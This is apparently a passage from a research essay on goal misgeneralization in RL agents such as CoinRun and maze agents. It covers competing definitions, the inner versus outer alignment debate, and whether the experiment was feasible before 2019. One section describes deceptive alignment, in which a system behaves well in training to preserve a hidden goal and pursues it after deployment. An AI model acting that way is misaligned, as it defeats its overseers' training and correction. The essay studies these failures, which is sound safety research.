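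To find the limit in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt two of the Procgen tasks as gridworlds and added one of their own, in which the cheese sits on a dish during training and apart from it at test time. Their agents received a 15-by-15 grid with the contents of each square marked, so no object could vanish as the red line had. They trained agents in the ordinary way on mixtures with different shares of distinguishing levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The table shows roughly what share was enough for the agents to pursue the true goal, with the earlier CoinRun figure for comparison.

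| Task | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Running right | 2% (the smallest share tried above zero) | Langosco and colleagues |
| Cheese on a dish | The dish | About 1% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Cheese in the corner | The corner | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Keys and Chests | Collecting keys | About 10% | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |

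The CoinRun figure comes from a different game and network input, so only the last three rows are strictly comparable. Those rows show a tenfold gap, plausibly because a corner is always in the same place, whereas the agent has to find a dish just as it has to find a piece of cheese, so following the dish is no easier. The explanation may be different for Keys and Chests, where Langosco and colleagues suggested that keys were an attractive proxy because they give more frequent feedback than chests.

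The 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* gives an argument for why training favors simpler goals. It starts from the intuition that a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters than a complicated one. The remaining parameters can vary without affecting the goal, so the simple goal occupies a larger region of the space that training searches, and training is more likely to end up there. By this argument, training favors "go to the end of the level" over "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and "collect shields and apples" over a rule that depends on whether there are monsters.

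The post includes no experiments, and its argument is incomplete because nobody can rank goals by simplicity without knowing how a given network encodes them. To a person, "yellow" and "line-shaped" seem about equally simple, but the maze agents' choices depended on which colour channel they had come to rely on and whether the object appeared at all in the shrunken image. A commenter on the post suggested that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than the size of the region. The tree world fits either view, since the agent learned the simple rule first and the complicated one later. An experiment to separate the two views has to control what the agent learns first.

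### Predicting the goal from the training history

In 2026, Brown and Young studied agents that moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, which makes twelve possible goals. They trained an agent on each goal for 3 million timesteps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million on each of the eight red or black goals. They left out the blue goals because they would have behaved like the red ones. This gave 12 agents with one goal in their history and 96 with two.

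For the test, they put two objects at a time in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. Adding a new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences among objects they had never seen together, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties.

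Shape generally mattered more to these agents than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest. Each object here filled a cell of 16 by 16 pixels, while the yellow gem in the 2022 maze took up at most four pixels, too few for an agent to make out its shape and learn to prefer it. This would explain why the two results seem to contradict each other.

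Agents kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly valued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training mostly strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it little about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

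Brown and Young explain this with a small model that has no maze or network. The model gives each colour and shape a weight, and an object's value depends on the weights of its colour and shape. Training on a goal object raises those weights until the object's value reaches a target.

A simplified version with equally strong features and a target of 1 shows how the pattern arises. Training on a red diamond raises both red and diamond from 0 to 0.5. When the goal changes to a red cross, red already supplies 0.5, so red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally. This leaves red at 0.75, cross at 0.25 and diamond still at 0.5. Given a diamond and a cross in an unfamiliar colour, this agent would favour the diamond, although crosses were its most recent goal. If the training order were reversed, it would favour the cross. In animal conditioning, psychologists call this effect "blocking". An animal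 that already expects food from one signal learns little about a second signal that accompanies it.

The full model lets features differ in strength and affect one another. Its 57 parameters are the same for all the agents. Brown and Young fitted them to a larger set of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. Given only a description of an agent's training, the model predicted the agent's favourite correctly in 87.71 percent of the pairs that were not near-ties. A version given only the last goal was right in 77.28 percent. On a harder measure, based only on which of the two objects the agent reached and excluding episodes in which it reached neither, the figures were 79.03 and 71.69 percent.

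These accuracies are for the data used to fit the model, but it did almost as well on training histories that Brown and Young had held back. It also did better than the competing models when fitted only to agents with one goal and then applied to agents with two. The order of the goals mattered less overall than the striking cases suggest, since a version that ignored order was still 87.10 percent accurate.

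For agents of this kind, we can now predict fairly well, before running an agent, which of two objects it will prefer. But the predictions rely on feature strengths estimated from hundreds of similar agents, and a different network or game would probably need new measurements. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each history. Changing the seed made a large difference in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, so some of the remaining errors may be due to chance and could not be predicted from any description of the training.

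The model also needs a list of features to weigh. In these mazes, every object had a colour and a shape, so the list already existed. CoinRun has no such list, and the researchers studying it could identify the proxies only by altering the game.

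## When a failure counts as pursuing the wrong goal

The 2021 team counted a CoinRun agent as pursuing the wrong goal if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. This rule of thumb works in CoinRun because the end of the level is an obvious goal. It doesn't help classify a character that runs in circles, or failures in a game whose proxies nobody has thought of. The first premise of the argument about the delay is that these agents show a failure of inner alignment. Supporting that premise requires a more general way to distinguish pursuing a wrong goal from having no goal.

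In their forum post, jbkjr and Langosco used "goal" informally. They had in mind what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They thought a more rigorous definition would be desirable but did not attempt one in their project. David Krueger, who joined the team after the first version of the paper came out, proposed one, which Langosco and colleagues adopted in 2022.

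### Agents and devices

The method comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). Some things are easier to predict from their mechanism, and others from their purpose. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is easier to predict from its purpose, because a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is four words.

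Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a trajectory, meaning a sequence of observations and actions, and considers two explanations for it. A device follows a fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent picks actions that serve some reward function. The observer doesn't know which rule or which reward function is at work, so the calculation covers many of each and averages over them, giving more weight to those that seemed more plausible beforehand. Langosco and colleagues use the same two averages, which can be written as

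$$P_A(\tau)=\sum_{R} w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R), \qquad P_D(\tau)=\sum_{d} w(d)\,P(\tau\mid d).$$

Here τ is the trajectory, *R* is a possible reward function, *d* is a possible device, and each *w* is a prior weight. The first sum, the agent mixture, is the probability of the trajectory if an agent pursuing a goal produced it. The second, the device mixture, is the probability of the trajectory if a fixed rule produced it.

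Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns a low reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function given the trajectory is proportional to $w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R)$. We can then define the "behavioral objective" precisely as the reward function that best explains what the agent did, given the observer's priors.

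### Scoring a walk

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a gridworld of 20 by 20 squares. They wrote rules to produce four kinds of walk rather than training agents. One kind imitates the maze agent that goes to the corner where the cheese used to be. The possible goals were the accessible squares, all equally likely beforehand. For each goal, they modeled an agent that takes a best step with probability 1 − ε and some other step otherwise, and averaged over every value of ε from 0 to 1. The devices choose each step using only the kind of square directly ahead: empty, wall, start or goal.

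An idealized walk shows how the scoring works. Suppose the walker takes 20 steps, each the only best step towards one particular square. Given that goal, the probability of the walk is

$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{20}\,d\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{21}.$$

Scores are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation. A probability of 1/21 gives a score of 3.0, and picking out the right goal from 400 possibilities adds 6.0, for a total of 9.0. Each point where two steps are equally good adds another 0.7. Guessing each of the 20 steps at random from the four directions would score 27.7, so a purposeful walk is better explained by its destination than by random choices.

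| Walk | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it crosses a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The last column follows from the other two. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then

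$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{P_A(\tau)}{P_A(\tau)+P_D(\tau)}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,a-d}},$$

where *a* and *d* are the agent and device scores. For the walk to the wrong place, *a* − *d* is −15.9. The odds in favour of an agent are about 8 million to one, and the probability rounds to 1. For the random walk, *a* − *d* is 3, which gives odds of about 20 to one against an agent and a probability of 0.047. Langosco and colleagues report 0.067, and rounding is enough to explain the gap. Scores that round to 72 and 69 can differ by anything from 2 to 4, which allows probabilities from 0.02 to 0.12, and a difference of 2.6 produces the reported figure.

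The misgeneralizing policy and the robust one both walk efficiently to a square, so the comparison of mixtures classes both as agents. Only its low reward shows that the misgeneralizing policy has failed.

The random walk's score also doesn't show that it behaves like a device. Guessing each of 50 steps at random from four directions gives a score of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, almost exactly the device score. So the device explanation did no better than chance, and the agent explanation did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues had obtained a similar result for a random walk of 100 steps, with a 0.92 probability of being a device. A low probability of being an agent can mean either that a simple rule fits the behaviour or that neither explanation does.

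This experiment checks the arithmetic. The researchers wrote the walks to fit the categories, and the calculation recovered those categories. The experiment gives no evidence that the behaviour of trained networks falls into them as neatly.

### From the gridworld to CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues didn't do the calculation for CoinRun, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. The main difficulty is computing $P(\tau\mid R)$, which requires knowing how an agent with a given goal would behave. In a gridworld with at most 400 positions, a computer can find the best step from every position for every goal. This is harder in CoinRun, where levels differ, enemies move, and the agent sees only an image.

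One standard method makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward, but calculating that probability requires a sum over all possible trajectories. With only four actions, an episode of 100 timesteps already has about 10⁶⁰ possible action sequences. Another method is to train an agent on each candidate reward and see how probable that agent makes the trajectory. The CoinRun-sized agents each took about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor, so a thousand candidates would take one processor more than three years. This method would also fail if the agents were trained on ordinary levels. An agent trained there to reach the coin learns to run right, so the method would assign a high probability to running past the coin under the coin reward.

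Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to choose the candidate goals and their weights. Gridworld goals are easy to list because each one is a square. A list of places would leave out "keep moving right", the objective that fits the CoinRun actor best, because it is a direction.

The choice of devices could reverse the verdict. Orseau and colleagues included a walker that follows walls. They found that the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explains its path far better than a desire to avoid walls, which an observer might be tempted to attribute to it. The score was 20.1 for devices and 45.6 for agents, where lower is better. Some of the CoinRun agent's trajectories could likewise be classified as a device's if the devices include rules such as "hold right, and jump when something is in the way" and short rules get most of the weight. Under the formal definition,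 those trajectories would not be goal misgeneralization.

Calling the CoinRun agent goal-directed is still reasonable. It gets past moving enemies, pits and buzzsaws on levels it has never seen, and a list of reflexes that could do this would be long. But this argument depends on an informal judgement of how long the list would be, and the agent is more like the thermostat than AlphaGo's network is.

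The result also depends on whether the calculation allows agents to switch goals. In the 2018 experiments, one walker headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It was classed as a device because the device score was 64.5 and the score for agents with one fixed goal was 92.1, and a lower score means a better fit. When the calculation allowed agents to switch goals, their score fell to 30.3 and the walker was classed as an agent. Langosco and colleagues left out switching in their gridworld, where it wasn't needed, but their Keys and Chests agent would need it because it alternates between keys and chests.

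### DeepMind's definition

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and other researchers at DeepMind give a definition that needs no priors and applies to any learning system. In the new situation, the model must have the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal. According to a companion forum post, *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, the failure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

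A model is capable of a task if it would do the task well after only a little further training or prompting, relative to what learning the task from scratch would take. This definition is provisional but testable. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well with no further tuning, whether or not it represents the goal internally.

The 2022 definition by Langosco and colleagues lacks the first requirement. If an agent could not have reached the coin in its new place, DeepMind's researchers would call the failure one of capability, even if the agent went purposefully elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence on this point. They retrained their agent for one two-thousandth as long as its original training, and its success with moved coins rose from 59 to 72 percent. An untrained agent would presumably have learned very little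 in that time, so most of the necessary skill was already there. But the retrained agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so it only partly meets the standard of doing the task well. The 2 percent experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it exposed agents to moved coins throughout training instead of retraining a finished agent.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions about the agent that learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Suppose the designers wanted lines. The agent walks efficiently to the gem and gets no reward, so it meets the definition of Langosco and colleagues. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image erased the line in about half the mazes. Tuning cannot teach a network to find an object that is missing from its input, so in those mazes the same walk is a capability failure under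 DeepMind's definition. That seems the better answer, since the agent could not see the line. The answer is less clear for the mazes where the line survived. An agent that relied on the green channel could hardly see a red line, but the red channel still contained the information, and someone would have to measure how quickly the agent could learn to use it.

DeepMind's definition also has a weakness, because almost any behaviour is consistent with some goal. Armstrong and colleagues showed their agent jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, which is perfect performance if the goal is to jump against that wall. The definition doesn't rule out such a goal, so readers have to judge which goals should count. The device mixture helps here because "always jump" is about the simplest possible rule, so the comparison would favour that rule over a strange goal as the explanation.

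### Whether the agent learned anything wrongly

The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so a natural objection is that the agent made no mistake, because it found one of two equally good solutions and the researchers judged it wrong afterwards.

The objection becomes sharper if we compare CoinRun with a hypothetical version that rewards the agent for reaching the spot beside the right-hand wall and ignores the coin, which always lies on that spot during training. The two versions produce the same images and rewards in training, so the same starting weights and random choices would produce the same network. If the researchers then moved the coin, that network would fail at the first game and succeed at the second. Whether the network has the wrong goal therefore depends on both the network and what its designers wanted, so examining the network alone could not reveal it.

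Langosco and colleagues accept most of this. They describe their CoinRun and maze environments as underspecified, and write that this makes goal misgeneralization unavoidable if the algorithm's inductive bias doesn't match what the designers intended. They compare it to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, and only behaviour in a new situation can distinguish them.

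Nate Soares (2023), in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, objected to the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that a system had the right concept and extended it wrongly in a new setting. His counterexample is evolution, which "trained" primates to pass on their genes. When some of them invented condoms, they weren't misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, because they had never had one. The CoinRun critic fits this description fairly well. A visible coin made no measurable difference to its estimate of future reward, so the network may never have learned a concept of the coin's value that it could misapply.

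In the replies, one commenter took "generalization" as a neutral term, meaning that a system is trained in some situations and acts in others. The "mis" then expresses the programmer's point of view, as when someone complains that a program did the wrong thing. Another thought this usage defensible but misleading, because it suggests that there is a natural, correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization" for an outcome the speaker simply dislikes. A third replied that it is the behavioral goal that misgeneralizes, meaning the goal an observer uses to predict the system, whatever is going on inside it.

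A commenter who called the 2022 definition "our definition" was more critical of it than most outsiders. The commenter noted that an agent's inner goal might concern things the game's reward function doesn't cover. The commenter also found it "generally sketchy" to apply a reward function beyond the situations seen in training, but knew of no alternative without similarly serious flaws. Applying the reward function this way is less of a problem for CoinRun than for most systems, because the reward for a moved coin is clear.

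Whether a failure counts as pursuing the wrong goal is unclear when people supply the reward. The DeepMind researchers treat InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings, as a borderline case because it gives informative answers to harmful requests. If the raters had approved such answers in training, the model was doing what the ratings rewarded. If no such requests came up, deciding whether the model has the wrong goal requires guessing how the raters would have judged its answers.

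### Whether the fault is an outer one

In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, published some months before the coin result, John Wentworth (2020) blamed the training set-up for apparent inner alignment failures. On his view, outer alignment means that, for every possible system, doing well in training is a good guide to doing well in deployment. If a trained system does badly after deployment, either it scored as well as possible in training, so the training objective failed to rule it out and the failure is outer, or the optimizer failed to find a higher-scoring system. Inner alignment problems can then arise only from imperfect optimization. The CoinRun agent's failure would be outer, because running right earns almost all the reward available on the training levels.

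Richard Ngo objected in the comments that some difference between training and deployment is inevitable, so in practice every problem would count as an outer alignment problem. Hubinger replied that outer alignment concerns only the objective function, and depends on what the best possible policy would do given unlimited data that includes the deployment situations. CoinRun's reward passes that test. Wentworth answered that unlimited data doesn't remove the difficulty, because a policy that maximizes average reward will sacrifice rare situations for common ones, so the proportions of situations in the data matter too. Hubinger's answer for reinforcement learning was to judge the best policy in the environment that the system will actually encounter.

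Wentworth later added an update conceding that the others were using the terms differently. They counted errors of generalization as inner alignment failures whether or not the system contained an optimizer. Wentworth considered this a reasonable way to divide the subject but thought the names were misleading.

Two experiments covered above suggest that an explanation of these failures has to include what the training process tends to find, as well as any fault in the set-up. DeepMind's researchers scattered the coins over the last fifth of each level, so a policy that sought coins only there would have done perfectly in training and badly afterwards. That set-up is also misaligned on Wentworth's definition, yet it produced an agent with the intended goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed only in their random seeds but ended up with different goals, which the set-up alone can't explain.

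Ngo later proposed, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, that researchers sort failures by their main cause, either incorrect rewards in training or the inductive biases that determine how a policy generalizes. By this criterion CoinRun is an inner failure, since every reward the agent received was correct. But the label is partly a matter of convention. Chris Leong argued in *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* (2024) that for narrow systems it depends on how one divides responsibility between the reward function and the rest of the training process. The choice of label doesn't change the prediction of what the agent will do or the remedy, which is to move some of the coins during training.

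### Goals as descriptions

Under both definitions, a goal is something that an observer attributes to a system. Orseau and colleagues explicitly describe the probability that a system is an agent as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge. A sceptic might conclude that "the agent pursues the end of the level" is a figure of speech.

Attributing a goal to an agent does, however, lead to predictions that can prove false, so the attribution can serve as a hypothesis even if it is a figure of speech. The test with the passable end wall refuted "it heads for the wall" as a description of the actor and supported "it runs right".

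Some agents are harder to describe in terms of goals than others. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment and found that they generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the choice between them was often inexplicable. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues. Similarly, the maze agent went for the cheese when it was near and for the corner otherwise. Saying that such agents pursue a single "wrong goal" leaves out the conditions under which they pursue it.

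Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent lacks skill or has a different preference. In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, the 2019 post that separated failures of capability from failures of objective, one commenter asked whether every capability failure could also be described as a failure of objective. The reply was that an observer who assumes a clumsy planner is perfect will infer a different reward function from its behaviour than the one it had. The commenter's example of a clear capability failure was a robot that searches for good plans using a reward its designers wrote down. In an unfamiliar setting, the search can fail to find a good plan even though the reward is still correct.

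The CoinRun agent has no written goal to inspect, so making the distinction requires additional evidence. The same commenter suggested fine-tuning, which is also DeepMind's test. Armstrong and colleagues' short retraining is a rough version of it.

### Search and deception

Neither definition requires the network to search for plans. The team originally called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure", a term from a 2020 post by Hubinger. In Hubinger's scheme, as summarized in a comment on Wentworth's post, strict inner alignment failures are the objective failures that occur in explicit optimizers. Langosco and colleagues showed an objective failure in the CoinRun agent, but they did not show that the agent is an explicit optimizer.

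Ngo favoured keeping the strict usage of "inner alignment". If the term covered all bad behaviour after a change of environment, it would include ordinary incompetence, such as that of the CoinRun agent after the team changed the contrast of its images. The looser usage is defensible only if it still requires the agent to remain capable. Researchers had already disagreed in 2019 about whether a demonstration needed to involve internal search.

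Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization and mesa-optimization can each occur without the other. A network that reacts without searching can still follow a proxy. A mesa-optimizer might pursue the right objective by means that nobody wanted, as when a system rewarded for accurate predictions makes them come true. The two ideas coincide only if "optimizer" covers anything that behaves as though it had a goal. AlphaGo's policy network would then be an optimizer even when it plays without looking ahead, and the term would no longer pick out systems that search.

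Showing that the CoinRun agent uses search would require evidence from inside the network, for instance that it computes the consequences of several routes before choosing one. Neither the behavioural tests nor the attribution maps were designed to detect this. The agent's behaviour gives little reason to suspect search, since running right requires no choice of route beyond the next obstacle. The mazes would be a better place to look, because an agent has to pick a path to a distant square. But reaching the corner of a new maze still doesn't show whether the network plans ahead or relies on learned cues at each junction.

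The evidence for deception is weaker still. In deceptive alignment, the case that worries many alignment researchers most, a system recognizes that it is in training, behaves well so that training will leave its goal alone, and acts on that goal once deployed. The CoinRun agent runs right before and after the change. Training rewarded it for reaching the end of the level, so it never had to conceal a preference for getting there.

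The first premise therefore holds only in the loose sense of inner alignment. The 2021 agents stayed competent in a new situation but failed to carry their training objective over to it. They are not evidence of learned search or hidden aims. By the same standard, an earlier agent with a correct reward would count as a precedent, even if it was not a planner, if it kept its skills after its environment changed and reliably pursued something other than its training objective.

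## Whether the experiment could have been run before 2019

Langosco and colleagues list their training settings in an appendix, and Cobbe and colleagues list theirs in the CoinRun paper of December 2018. Comparing the two lists directly tests the second premise, that the 2021 agents could have been produced with what was available before 2019.

Recurrent memory lets a network carry information from one timestep to the next. The learning rate sets how much each update changes the network. The entropy bonus is a small extra reward during training that encourages the agent to vary its actions, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

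| Ingredient | CoinRun paper, December 2018 | 2021 experiment | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | July 2017 |
| Image network | IMPALA-CNN, and an older network for comparison | IMPALA-CNN | February 2018 |
| Recurrent memory | None | None | Not needed |
| Parallel copies of the game | 256 (8 workers with 32 each) | 256 (4 workers with 64 each) | December 2018 |
| Discount factor | 0.999 | 0.999 | December 2018 |
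| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | December 2018 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 | 0.01 | December 2018 |
| Training length | 256 million timesteps | 200 million timesteps | December 2018 |
| Training levels | 100 to 16,000, or unlimited | 100,000 | December 2018 |
| Game | Original CoinRun | Procgen's CoinRun | December 2018 for the original, December 2019 for Procgen's |

Anyone could have chosen the numerical settings earlier, so their dates are the latest possible ones. The match extends to smaller details, such as playing 256 timesteps per copy in each round and going over the resulting data three times, probably because the settings were copied from earlier work. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) kept most of the 2018 values for its Procgen agents, and the 2021 settings are the same as those in that paper.

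The game is the only part of the experiment that dates from after 2018, since the 2021 team used the version from OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019). According to Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, that version is "significantly more difficult" because it lacks the speed squares. Without them, an agent that sees one image at a time and has no memory cannot tell how fast it is moving. The original game was therefore easier for such an agent to learn.

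The experiment also needed levels with the coin in an unusual place. OpenAI released the code for the original game, so an outsider could have edited the part that places the coin. The 2018 paper also includes a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, in which several coins are scattered at random across the level and the agent sometimes has to backtrack to collect them. This variant would have been a poor test for an ordinary CoinRun agent, because its levels are larger, its images lack the speed squares, and a level ends only when the agent has every coin, dies or runs out of time. But it shows that OpenAI's researchers could already put coins in places other than the far right.

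### What a training run would have cost

Langosco and colleagues report that each training run took about 30 hours on one V100, a graphics processor made by Nvidia. This gives a speed of

$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000}{30 \times 3{,}600} \approx 1{,}850 \text{ timesteps per second.}$$

At that speed, the 256 million timesteps of the 2018 paper would take about 38 hours. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues report a similar speed for Procgen, with 200 million timesteps taking about 24 hours of GPU time, or 2,300 timesteps per second.

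V100s could be rented more than a year before CoinRun came out. Amazon (2017) announced its first machines with them on 26 October 2017. According to TOP500's *Amazon Is First Cloud Provider to Launch V100 GPU Instances*, the price in the United States was $24.48 an hour for eight, or $3.06 each. Vantage's *p3.2xlarge* still lists the Amazon machine with a single V100 at $3.06 an hour, so the price was very probably the same in 2018.

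A 30-hour run would then have cost about $92, and a 38-hour run about $118. Ten 30-hour runs, one for each of ten random seeds, would have cost about $920. The rental included eight virtual processors to run the game. Over 30 hours they supply 240 processor-hours, and a Procgen run needs about 60.

These figures assume that the original CoinRun ran about as fast as the Procgen version, which OpenAI had optimized for speed. If it ran five times slower, a full run of 256 million timesteps would still have cost less than $600. Testing would have added little to the cost, because 10,000 test levels contain at most 10 million timesteps. These would take an hour and a half at the training speed, and an agent plays faster when it isn't learning.

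A graduate student could have paid for this, so the price of computing does not explain why nobody ran the experiment in 2019.

### The test of a published agent

The table doesn't show whether an agent trained on the original CoinRun would have failed in the same way, because the 2021 team trained its agents on Procgen's version. The best evidence is the published agent from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which was trained on the original game and went past the moved coin just as the team's agents did.

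OpenAI's researchers had designed and trained this agent to study how it recognized objects, not to produce a wrong goal. In the ordinary game, it failed only about one level in 200.

The agent differed somewhat from the 2018 design, however. Hilton and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion timesteps, roughly eight times as long as in the 2018 paper, and used four times as many parallel copies of the game. They also simplified the IMPALA network to make it easier to interpret, cutting its image-processing layers from 12 to 5. At the 2021 team's speed, a run of that length would take about 300 hours and cost about $900.

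The 2021 agents used the 2018 network and trained for nearly as long as the 2018 agents, but on a later version of the game. The published agent played the 2018 version, with a later network and a much longer training run. Neither learned to go for the coin. Both were trained with PPO on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, as were the 2018 agents, so it would be surprising if the exact combination from December 2018 had produced an agent that went for the coin.

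Hilton pointed out that the test levels also lacked the speed squares, so this test alone could not rule out the missing squares as the reason the agent went past the coin. But the 2021 agents had trained without the squares and went past the coin too. The agent in this test also still reached the end of the level, so the squares' absence did not destroy its skill.

Hilton and colleagues had come close to describing the ambiguity. In explaining why their attribution method sometimes gave an object the wrong sign, they noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percent when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 percent for each, or add 3 percent for the coin and subtract 1 percent for the wall. The two solutions give nearly the same estimates in training. Similarly, the network could add the full 2 percent for the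 wall and nothing for the coin, which is roughly what the 2021 team found in its own critic. The article also observes that the agent never saw a coin in the left half of its view, because the image is centred on the character, which approaches the coin from the left. The agent therefore had no experience of a coin it had already passed.

The published agent dates from 2020, so the test shows that the 2018 game and algorithm were enough to produce the failure, but not that anyone had such an agent in 2018. The most likely candidates are the agents in the 2018 paper itself. Cobbe and colleagues trained 90 agents, five for each combination of two networks and nine sets of levels. Five of these combined IMPALA-CNN with unlimited levels. If the researchers kept the weights, they could have tested these five on moved coins without further training. The paper reports no such test, but it is fairly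 safe to infer from the later agents that these five would have run past the coin.

### Competence on new levels

Computing power was cheap by 2018, but agents that could play levels they had never seen were harder to obtain. Goal misgeneralization requires an agent to stay competent after its environment changes, and for most of the 2010s researchers trained game-playing agents in ways that did not give them this ability.

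Cobbe and colleagues measured how the number of training levels affected success on new levels. In December 2018 they tested only on the most difficult levels. In the 2019 version of the paper they used levels of every difficulty, so the scores are higher. The older network in the last column is Nature-CNN, a three-layer network that DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in 2015.

| Training levels | IMPALA-CNN, hard levels only (2018) | IMPALA-CNN, all levels (2019) | Nature-CNN, all levels (2019) |
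|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.4% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| 4,000 | 87.2% | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| Unlimited | 95.5% | 98.3% | 90.0% |

The 66.6 percent in the first row is a worse result than it looks. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents that could not see the game, to find out what score an agent could get without real skill. On Procgen's CoinRun, these blind agents scored 5 out of 10, so they reached the coin on about half the levels. If blind agents would have done about as well on the original game, an agent trained on 100 levels had gone only a third of the way from blind play to perfect play.

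The moved-coin experiment would have been very hard to interpret with a weak agent. Suppose that running right misses the coin on 40 percent of the levels an agent survives. An agent that survives 95 levels out of 100 would run past the coin on 38 and die on 5, which is a clear pattern that needs an explanation. An agent that survives only 30 would run past the coin on 12 and die on 70. Observers would conclude that this agent was bad at new levels, which researchers already knew about such agents, and would take the 12 missed coins as further evidence of that.

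A researcher with a weak agent could have tried to get around this by moving the coin only in the agent's training levels, where its skill would not have been in doubt. But an agent that runs past a moved coin in a familiar level may only be repeating a memorized route, so the researcher would learn little about its goal. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on 100 levels, its critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, which they took as a sign that the network had memorized how many timesteps were left.

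The usual training methods of the time made memorization likely. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues showed this in an experiment that approximated the standard practice for Atari games. The agent always started on the same first level and moved to the next one in a fixed sequence whenever it succeeded. In most games it became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that it had learned almost nothing it could use on other levels. Someone who had moved the goal in such a game would have seen a capability failure.

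Before CoinRun came out, it was not widely known that the remedy was to train on thousands of levels. One of the main findings of the 2018 paper was that agents need far more training levels to perform well on new ones than earlier work on transfer between environments had used. Hilton and colleagues later found the same pattern with their own network, which solved about 63 percent of new levels after training on 100 levels, 90 percent after 3,000, and more than 99 percent after 100,000. A researcher who thought of the experiment in early 2018 might have trained on a few hundred levels, seen the agent keep dying, and given up.

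The newer network mattered less than the number of training levels, at least in the original CoinRun. With unlimited levels, Nature-CNN solved 90.0 percent of new levels, though only 77.2 percent of the hard ones. An agent that fails one level in ten is good enough to show that it runs past coins, so a demonstration in that game would not have depended on the 2018 network. The choice of network mattered much more in Procgen, where Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues reported that, across all 16 games, Nature-CNN "almost completely fails to train".

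### The earliest date for each demonstration

Each demonstration had to wait for something different.

| Demonstration | What it had to wait for | Earliest feasible date |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with a moved coin | Release of the game | December 2018 |
| A similar platform game, written for the purpose | PPO and a level generator | Second half of 2017 |
| Cheese in the corner, colour against shape, Keys and Chests | Generated mazes and agents that can solve new ones | 2018 on published results, probably earlier |
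| Monsters and shields, chopping trees | A small grid and a deep reinforcement learning algorithm | Probably about 2015 |

CoinRun has the most certain date. Someone who downloaded the game in its first week could have trained an agent in two days and tested it before the end of 2018. They would have needed to already have the idea and know what to change, so early 2019 is a more realistic date outside OpenAI. The experiment was possible somewhat earlier inside OpenAI, since the researchers must have had the game long enough to train their 90 agents.

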